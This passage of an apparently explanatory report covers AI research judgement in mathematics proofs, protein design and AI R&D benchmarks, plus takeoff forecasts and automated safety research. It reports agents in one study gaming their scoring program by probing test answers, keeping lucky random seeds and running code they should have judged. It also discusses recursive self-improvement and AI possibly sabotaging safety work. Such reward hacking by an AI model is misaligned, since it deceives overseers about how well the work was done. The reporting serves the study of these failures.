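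The checker also doesn't reward clarity. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who studied one of OpenAI's October proofs, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A lab that wants models to write proofs people can learn from will need another signal, and mathematicians' opinions are an obvious source.

### Proteins have to go to the laboratory

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

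This is close to the success rate in mathematics, but finding the successful designs is much harder because a laboratory has to make each protein and measure whether it sticks to its target. Each test takes time and money, and measurement error can make a failure look like a success.

An 11% success rate is still very useful if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. The results could also train a later model. Unlike another proof, they would add facts about the world that reasoning from existing data might not have settled.

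Binding is only an early requirement for a drug. A protein that binds may do nothing useful in the body, or cause harm, and researchers may need years of trials to find out. A lab that trained a model to maximise binding would therefore be using a proxy for a safe and effective drug. By contrast, once a proof passes the checker, the theorem needs no further testing.

### Original ideas or better use of old ones?

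Mathematicians disagreed about how original the unit-distance proof was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist whom OpenAI quotes, thinks it shows models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model had not invented something fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Several experts in the same article thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because such proofs usually require new insights that apply to other problems.

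A simple explanation fits both views. A model trained on most of mathematics can try tools from number theory on a geometry problem, and it can keep working through long, unpromising calculations. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto similarly told Scientific American that AI can work "in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". If this explanation is right, the result is an impressive example of combining existing knowledge.

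Later results are harder to explain in this way. In October, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, at first thought a code used in the proof was "alien craziness". After studying the proof with colleagues, she identified this new kind of code as its main innovation and picked out other ingredients that may be useful elsewhere.

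Models have also bypassed an approach that experts had spent years developing. The determinant and the permanent are formulas applied to a square table of numbers, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent is not. Ketan Mulmuley developed a research programme, based on geometry and symmetry, to attack a closely related question. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture without using that programme, by what Aaronson calls a more direct route.

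To find a long proof, a model has to decide which intermediate results to try and when to abandon them. These decisions about how to work on a problem are matters of tactical taste, and in these cases the models made them better than the specialists had. A finished proof is weaker evidence of how efficiently the model made these decisions, since the model may have tried thousands of dead ends, which would have been too expensive if each had required an experiment.

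### Choosing a problem worth solving

A proof checker doesn't measure strategic taste, the choice of what to work on. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model trained only on its results would get the same reward for either.

A conjecture's statement often doesn't include the reason it matters. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that certain formulas with many yes-or-no inputs always have at least one input that substantially influences the result. Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that they cared because it would rule out large quantum speed-ups on most inputs for a wide class of problems. An AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, but Aaronson and Ambainis had seen its connection to quantum computers 17 years earlier.

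Software has proposed useful conjectures before. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared numerical properties of networks and listed inequalities that held in all its examples. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the number of points in the largest set with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988, and Graffiti's conjectures led to many other papers. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties to compare and the rules for discarding dull conjectures.

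People had a similar role in a 2021 project by DeepMind and several mathematicians. A neural network learned to predict one property of knots from others, and the researchers worked out which of those others mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used that result to formulate a conjecture, found that it was false, and proved a corrected version. The network found an unexpected pattern, but only among quantities that people had suspected might be related.

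These examples show that machines can help pose good questions within a subject that someone has already mapped out. There is much less evidence that language models can choose the subject. The best-known AI results of 2026 all answer questions that people had already asked, often decades earlier.

Many of those involved expect people to keep this role. OpenAI wrote in May that people choose the problems that matter. After the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence insisted that mathematicians must be able to formulate their own questions. Moshkovitz imagined a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" that AI can check and implement. But these statements are partly hopes about what mathematicians should do, and they don't show that models can't learn to pose questions well.

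It would be difficult to test how well models pose mathematical questions, because the value of a good question may not be clear for decades. Researchers could ask models and mathematicians for new conjectures, hide who wrote each one, and see which led to further work. Like citation counts, this would use other researchers' attention as a proxy for quality. AI might at least shorten the wait, since models can now explore the consequences of a conjecture in hours.

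### How much expertise still has to come from people

Expertise doesn't have to come from people when a question is stated precisely and a program can check the answer. Models have solved such problems after leading specialists had failed, and on the unit distance problem most of those specialists had expected the opposite answer. An AI company has little reason to pay a geometer to label promising approaches when a model can try hundreds and a program can check whether any of them worked.

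People supplied a great deal before the models started. The number theory in the unit-distance proof was already in print, and so were most of the problems. The list of famous open problems, which AI companies got for free, is a valuable set of frontier judgements because generations of mathematicians have decided which questions deserve attention.

AI developers will need new problems as models work through the existing ones. In subjects without an automatic checker, they will also need a way to tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, which for many questions about the natural world still means running an experiment.

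## How good is AI judgement in real AI research?

AI research falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Results often arrive within hours, but researchers still have to decide which experiment to run first and whether to trust an odd result. Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have tested models on such decisions. Models do well when someone else has set the goal and results come back quickly, but much worse when they have to decide what is worth measuring.

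### Choosing the next step

In June 2026, Anthropic reported on a test built from its own researchers' work. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March in which they used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Several Claude models read the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

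Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. That is roughly 66 wins for Opus 4.5 and 83 for Mythos Preview, so the improvement is probably real, but with so few moments its true size could be anywhere from one or two percentage points to about 25.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that a model has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a sound next step 70% of the time. If the test uses only the moments when the researcher picked badly, the model will still pick well in 70% of them and beat the researcher. Even a model that was right less often than the researcher could score 64%.

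To check whether the Claude judge was biased towards other Claudes' suggestions, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, whereas a judge that simply preferred them would have chosen them in both sets. But this set is skewed towards the researcher as much as the first was skewed towards the models. When a researcher has already made a sound choice, an equally good model will often suggest the same thing, which can't count as better. Anthropic would need to pick moments at random to find out who has better judgement overall.

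Hindsight also gives any sensible alternative an advantage, because the judge knows that the researcher's detour led nowhere but has to guess where the model's untried suggestion would have led. This probably helps old and new models alike, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. Anthropic presents the result as a way to track models over time rather than a like-for-like comparison with people.

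### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

Jaffe and Sherburn made a more direct comparison. They recruited 24 experts for eight AI research problems, at least two per problem, and used the best expert's attempt on each as the standard. Every attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, would need about 17 GPU hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1, the best expert's level. An average run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

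The trend depends on the measure. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, performance doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date. The two measures could differ because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert gains one point for each doubling of computing, a model that finishes one point ahead has a multiplier of 2, and one that finishes three points ahead has a multiplier of 8. Steady gains in score would then look like exponential gains in efficiency. The multiplier may still be the more useful number for a lab that is short of processors.

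Models did worse than people on TASTE, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, but its task differs from the one in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. There, a model runs an experiment and adjusts its plan based on the result, so it can recover from a poor first guess. In TASTE, it has to pick the more promising of two projects before anyone has run either, and its choice is graded against a person's opinion.

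### Nine agents and one research problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave models a whole project. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which Burns's team had posed in 2023. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion. The agents had to recover as much as possible of the performance gap between the two at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The strong models in Burns's experiments had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

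Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and submitted predictions to a program that returned a score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. They closed 97% of the gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and closed 23%.

The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They were free to invent new methods, while the two researchers were tuning four from earlier papers, and their 800 hours is several times what two people can work in a week. Still, the agents' ideas were varied and most make sense, as these examples show.

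| Method | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Look inside the strong model for a signal that separates better answers from worse ones, and rely most on labels that agree with it | 93% |
| Estimate how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, and correct the doubtful ones | 78% |
| Keep the half of the examples whose labels fit best with how the strong model groups them | 75% |
| Train first on the labels the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them | 68% |
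| Trust a label less if the strong model learned little from that example | 62% |
| Best of the earlier methods, tuned by people | 23% |

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected several of these directions to fail. One method, which keeps examples that fit the strong model's groupings, seemed alien to them, but they could still understand it.

The agents also cheated in ways that no researcher had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to try many random starting points, keep the luckiest and build on it. On a set of programming questions, agents avoided the research problem by running the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers used the chatbot questions for the main experiment because those were harder to exploit. But the agents could still submit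 as often as they liked, so the 97% may partly reflect fitting the test.

For this reason, the results on new material matter more. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's own first guesses were much weaker. The team then used the method of correcting doubtful labels to train Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out Sonnet's own opinions, which the method relies on. If so, the method might still work, but somebody would have to diagnose the problem first.

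### Does a lab need taste or just variety?

People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and in the best run they also gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described approach to start from. Nine agents without these starting points improved more slowly, ended with a lower score and soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. A model with good taste should try something else when the other agents are all trying the same thing.

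More detailed guidance didn't help, at least when it came from a model. The team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, and this worked much worse than a vague direction. The ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled turned out to be ineffective. A fixed workflow also held the agents back. When they could choose their own steps, they tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before running full training, as an experienced researcher would.

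Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". If only results matter, nine agents trying different things may do as well as one researcher with excellent instincts. This is plausible when attempts are cheap. Each training run in their study took less than two hours, so 800 hours allowed at least 400 runs. If every run had cost $1 million, 400 runs would have cost $400 million, and a researcher who could rule out half of the ideas in advance would have saved $200 million. Variety can replace taste in small experiments, but a lab's most important decisions concern its largest training runs, which it can't afford to repeat many times.

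The same study suggests that people's judgement will be needed next to design scores. If agents can improve any score, the difficult part is designing one that is worth improving and that they can't cheat.

### Can models design the test?

METR has tried giving models that job. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) look at abilities that could speed up AI research and warn in the title that these are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the results on judgement.

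In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. A useful evaluation has to measure something that matters, be neither too easy nor impossible, and resist shortcuts. Preventing shortcuts is difficult for people too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues put a lot of effort into closing them off in their own tests, and their agents still found several.

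Newer models appear to be improving at evaluation design. According to Newsroom America, METR rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". This rating seems inconsistent with the models producing nothing useful, unless the bar is something like basic competence and METR's staff require more before they will use an evaluation. The scores are also the opinions of one organisation's staff, who know what their own evaluations need, and another group might have found some of the designs useful.

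In a second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR probably used Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated criticisms, since METR (2026) had used it two months earlier for one of five tasks in a test of Opus 5.5. If so, human performance here means how closely people agree with a group average after long discussions. The models' lower scores could mean that they reason badly about such arguments, or that they have not learned the standards one group of raters agreed on.

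OpenAI found a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks that employees had given them than on METR's original suite. But the original tasks were easier as well as more verifiable, so difficulty alone could explain the gap. To separate the effects of difficulty and verifiability, a lab would need tasks that take people equally long, some with an automatic check and some without.

Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Automatic tests can cover hundreds of tasks at little cost, but each judgement task takes experts' time, and their standards may change from year to year. A lab can therefore track its models' coding progress from month to month without knowing whether their judgement is keeping up.

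### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Tests of separate skills don't show how much researchers delegate in practice. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work.

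If the ratings are roughly right, researchers now trust Claude with decisions they kept for themselves six months earlier. But the figure depends on what counts as leading. A researcher might ask which of several ways of cleaning data works best, and Claude might design the experiments, run them and recommend one. Claude would then have led that work in a reasonable sense, although the researcher decided that the question was worth asking.

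Claude's share can also rise when people do no less than before. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. If people lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 extra ones, Claude's share is 26%, although it has replaced nobody. Some of the extra projects may be valuable, but the share wouldn't show how many.

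Two other Anthropic documents suggest that people were still making most of the larger choices. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. These sessions came from a wide range of occupations and ended before the reported surge in AI-led work. But the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in late September, still describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

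This is consistent with the 26% figure, since a junior employee can lead a quarter of a team's projects and still be unable to replace the person who assigns those projects. The figure also doesn't measure the speed of progress, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts at about twice the earlier rate.

### A late skill or a missing one?

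Anthropic offers two explanations for the remaining gap. Research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Alternatively, more computing power and data may be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then depend on a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the design behind current leading models.

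If taste is a skill that models learn late, each generation should get better at choosing next steps, designing evaluations and picking problems, without a breakthrough. Judgement would trail coding, perhaps by a year or two, but it would keep improving past the level of an ordinary researcher to that of the best. If scaling can't produce taste, scores should rise until models are competent and then level off, even as coding scores and training budgets keep growing. Buying another hundred thousand expert comparisons would then make little difference.

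Most of the recent results fit both explanations. Models have gone from 51% to 64% on the next-step test and from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it, but they started low, and both explanations allow for improvement up to the level of a competent researcher. They differ only on what happens beyond that level. Jaffe and Sherburn's result is the most relevant, since Opus 5.5 beat the best of the experts they recruited for each problem. That counts against a ceiling at the level of a competent researcher, at least for designing experiments with a goal fixed in advance, though nobody has a comparable result for choosing the goal.

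Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure, including vaguer ones such as code quality, has followed the same kind of curve. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the capabilities a company can measure are mostly the ones with a clear way of scoring, which also makes them easy to train. If some part of research taste has no good measure, Anthropic wouldn't see it failing to improve.

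The comparison with jokes has a related weakness. Many people can tell whether an explanation of a joke is right, and the internet contains a huge number of jokes and reactions to them. There is no similar supply of correct answers about which research directions will succeed. Models might therefore acquire taste late and still need different data from what labs have scaled up so far, such as the results of many more experiments.

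### Researchers' work sessions as training data

Labs may already have some of the missing training data. Anthropic describes the sessions in its next-step test only as test material, but labs could also train models on such records. Each session shows what the researcher knew at some point, what she tried and what happened. If the first direction failed and a later one worked, the two form a preference pair, labelled by the outcome rather than anyone's opinion. Sessions also contain the failures that published papers leave out and habits that an experienced researcher might never think to write down, such as which graph she looks at first.

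The lab has paid for this work anyway. If 1,000 researchers each produce two such pairs a week, the lab collects about 100,000 a year. TASTE's pairs each took about an hour of researchers' time, so at $90 an hour, collecting 100,000 that way would cost roughly $9 million. Unlike published papers, the lab's records would be private.

Luck would make many of the labels wrong. Suppose a certain kind of crash comes from a damaged data file seven times out of ten. A sensible researcher checks the file first, and three times out of ten this is a detour. With enough sessions these accidents average out, and the model learns that checking the file is usually right. But if the lab trains only on detours, like those Anthropic selected for its main test, the training data contains only the three cases in which checking the file wasted time, and the model learns not to do it. The lab therefore has to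 include the sessions that went well.

A researcher whose first idea works never learns whether another would have been better. A lab could find out by returning to a saved point in the research session, having an agent try the alternative and comparing the outcomes. This might cost a few dollars for a software fault, but for a large training run it would cost as much as the original run.

The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study also logged every negative result and dead end, and the team expects these logs to be useful for training future agents. However, agents without guidance tend to converge on a few approaches, so a model trained mainly on their logs would learn little about approaches no agent tried. Human sessions could correct this, but only while people make the decisions. When a researcher accepts Claude's plan unchanged, the session records the outcome of Claude's judgement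 and adds nothing about her own.

Customers' sessions would far outnumber a lab's own, and some come from scientists in other fields. Using them is more delicate because a drug company, for example, has good reason to keep its record of failed experiments private.

A model learns mostly tactical taste from sessions, since they cover hours or days of work towards a goal that somebody chose earlier. Researchers usually choose the goal in meetings and private conversations. A lab that wanted to train a model on those choices would have to write down which projects it considered, what people expected from each and why it rejected the ones it did. It would also have to fund some of the rejected projects to find out whether rejecting them was a mistake.

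## What follows if good research judgement stays scarce?

If models learn to write code and run experiments but people still have to choose the research, AI progress will speed up by much less than the models do. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the general point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose that choosing directions takes 10% of a project's time and stays at human speed, while the rest runs 20 times faster. The whole project then runs

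$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/20} \approx 6.9$$

times faster, and choosing now takes up 69% of its time. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would run only 10 times faster, because the original 10% would remain.

### What the calculation leaves out

Amdahl's law accounts for the time a choice takes but not how good the choice is. If the researchers in the example spent twice as long choosing, their projects would run 4.1 times faster instead of 6.9. But if the extra thought made each result twice as valuable, the lab would produce 8.2 times as much value per month as before the speedup, compared with 6.9 times if they chose quickly.

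Good choices matter even more when computing power is limited, because writing an experiment's code faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. Suppose a project's time is 10% choosing, 30% waiting for experiments and 60% coding. Making the coding 20 times faster would make the whole project 2.3 times faster, and making it instant would raise that only to 2.5. If better choices also halved the number of experiments and the amount of code they needed, the project with 20-fold faster coding would be 3.8 times faster than it was originally.

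Labs can get round slow human choices to some extent, because people can pick the next project while agents work on the last one.

### A forecast built on research taste

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a mathematical model in which taste eventually matters more than coding. The December 2025 version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages. In the first, AI improves at programming until it can replace a project's entire coding staff. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. The group calls this milestone the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), because such a system could do all of a company's AI research without people. In the third, AI systems improve their successors, possibly until those successors are far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive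 tasks.

The length of the second stage depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when AI can do all the coding. It also depends on how quickly that taste improves and how much research speeds up when coding is faster. A shortage of processors for experiments can limit that speedup.

Progress in the third stage accelerates only if each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last. In the fastest cases, better taste is enough to cause this without more computing power or better coding. The group calls this a *taste-only singularity*. Whether it happens depends on whether better taste increases the value of each experiment enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

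In a simplified version, each doubling takes $h$ times as much research effort as the last, while better taste makes each experiment $v$ times as valuable. If the lab runs the same number of experiments every month,

$$\text{time for the next doubling} = \text{time for the last doubling} \times \frac{h}{v}$$

With $h = 1.5$ and $v = 2$, a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by doublings of 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so something else, such as a physical limit, would have to stop them. With the same $h$ but $v = 1.2$, the doublings take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, so progress slows. If models could learn taste only from expensive new experiments, $v$ might stay below $h$ however well they could code.

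The December 2025 version assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, rather than modelling a data shortage separately. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved the median of his own timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and data might hold back progress. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if labs couldn't fully rely on AI-generated data.

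### The 2027 forecast

The group's forecasts had hardly changed by August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave median dates for full automation of coding that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They had also begun to account for the time a lab needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast acceleration less likely in their forecasts.

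Three months later, the forecasts were much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected a SAR soonest, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. Their methods give these dates:

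| Method | Forecast date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic | February 2027 |

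The taste extrapolation gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Neither date includes further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. The full model does, and in the typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI's taste is already as good as the median researcher's in September 2026.

The full model's estimate of that level of taste is based on the pace of progress, so the estimate could be badly wrong if something else caused the faster pace. A straight-line extrapolation also assumes that taste won't level off once models are competent. If it does, a SAR could be much further away than the trend suggests.

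The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on much of the same information. The authors say METR's report influenced them most. Before that report, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November was less than 4%. They have suggested several reasons why their model was wrong but have not settled on one.

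### Is Anthropic progressing twice as fast?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a report that METR published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

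The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use this figure for the AI-driven speed-up in their forecast.

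METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that models are getting better at choosing research directions. People could still be making those choices while AI does more of the work. Coding can also speed up more than research as a whole. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

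Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether human judgement was a bottleneck.

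Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

### How much faster are the researchers?

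Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double overall progress, researchers' own work has to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must contribute three times as much for the total to double. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

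Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12.

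If AI makes the work it helps with 20 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that a tenfold overall speed-up is possible only if no more than about 5% of the work, including human judgement, stays at human speed. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August. But a person leading a project can still decide much faster with AI's help, for instance because a model has already summarised the results.

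Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the researchers are working so much faster. He points out that a lab with more productive researchers would normally give them more processors for experiments, and METR did not rule out that the extra processors explained part of the acceleration. In a model he cites, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times faster.

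Tadepalli also cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. From this, he calculates that AI makes their work only about 1.3 times faster. Assuming the same 20-fold speed-up for the work AI helps with, researchers would still do about three quarters of their work at human speed. The survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full speed-up is probably larger. Still, researchers can picture the trade-off, so their answers seem more reliable than direct estimates of how many times faster they work.

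Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, other fields may not follow quickly. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress often think progress will depend on collecting data outside AI research, which METR's estimate doesn't cover. A company could have an excellent automated AI researcher and still have to wait for drug trials or pay geologists to drill.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

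Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for Google DeepMind's new model, reports no significant speed-up. Tadepalli considers the lab's results on research automation closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. The lack of a speed-up doesn't show what is holding the lab back, which could equally be human judgement or a shortage of processors.

*Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that, a month later, the lab's chief described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a significant factor in the lab's recent gains. This may be consistent with the October report, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. But it weakens one of Tadepalli's arguments, that since DeepMind caught up with its rivals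 despite having weaker internal models, AI's help with research can't be decisive.

### Why safety research is harder to check

*Capabilities research* aims to improve what models can do, and a researcher can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. *Alignment research* aims to make models reliably do what people intend. The result that matters is how a powerful model behaves when it could cause serious harm, but researchers can't safely put a model in that position to find out.

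In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but the researchers are concerned with those where people's judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that alignment research depends heavily on such tasks, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing and how much a test on a small, safe model shows about a powerful one.

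The final task is to estimate from all the evidence whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but rest on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, a safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the ten tests are independent and the model passes all of them, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%.

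Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous model would pass every test. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9/1024}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1024} \approx 9\%$$

This is more than 90 times higher, and a thousand more tests based on the same theory would hardly change it. Even if every result were correct, a lab that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

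Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI for this research would make mistakes harder to catch, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and these may differ from the ones humans make. A large volume of work also leaves reviewers less time for each paper. Training on people's approval will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose them, but here a lab might release a dangerous model first.

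Buying more expert judgements won't solve this if experts share mistaken beliefs. The paper discusses two alternatives, both with unsolved problems. A lab could train models on related questions that have known answers, such as the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests don't really measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict a poor measure. A lab could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two models debate it and asking a person to assess the point on which they disagree. Some of the smaller judgements may still be too hard, and nobody has a good way to combine them when their errors are related.

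### Would scarce judgement slow safety work more?

AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research if a larger share of safety work has to stay at human speed. Suppose that share is 10% in capabilities research and 40% in safety research, and AI makes everything else 20 times faster. Capabilities research would then run 6.9 times faster and safety research only 2.3 times faster. Nobody has measured the real shares, but the example shows how a modest difference could become a large gap. Baig and colleagues' study offers some support for the idea that safety judgements are especially difficult, since the safety researchers in it agreed little more often than chance when they worked alone.

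However, some safety research is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks, that have established benchmarks. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing their results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

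The team compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

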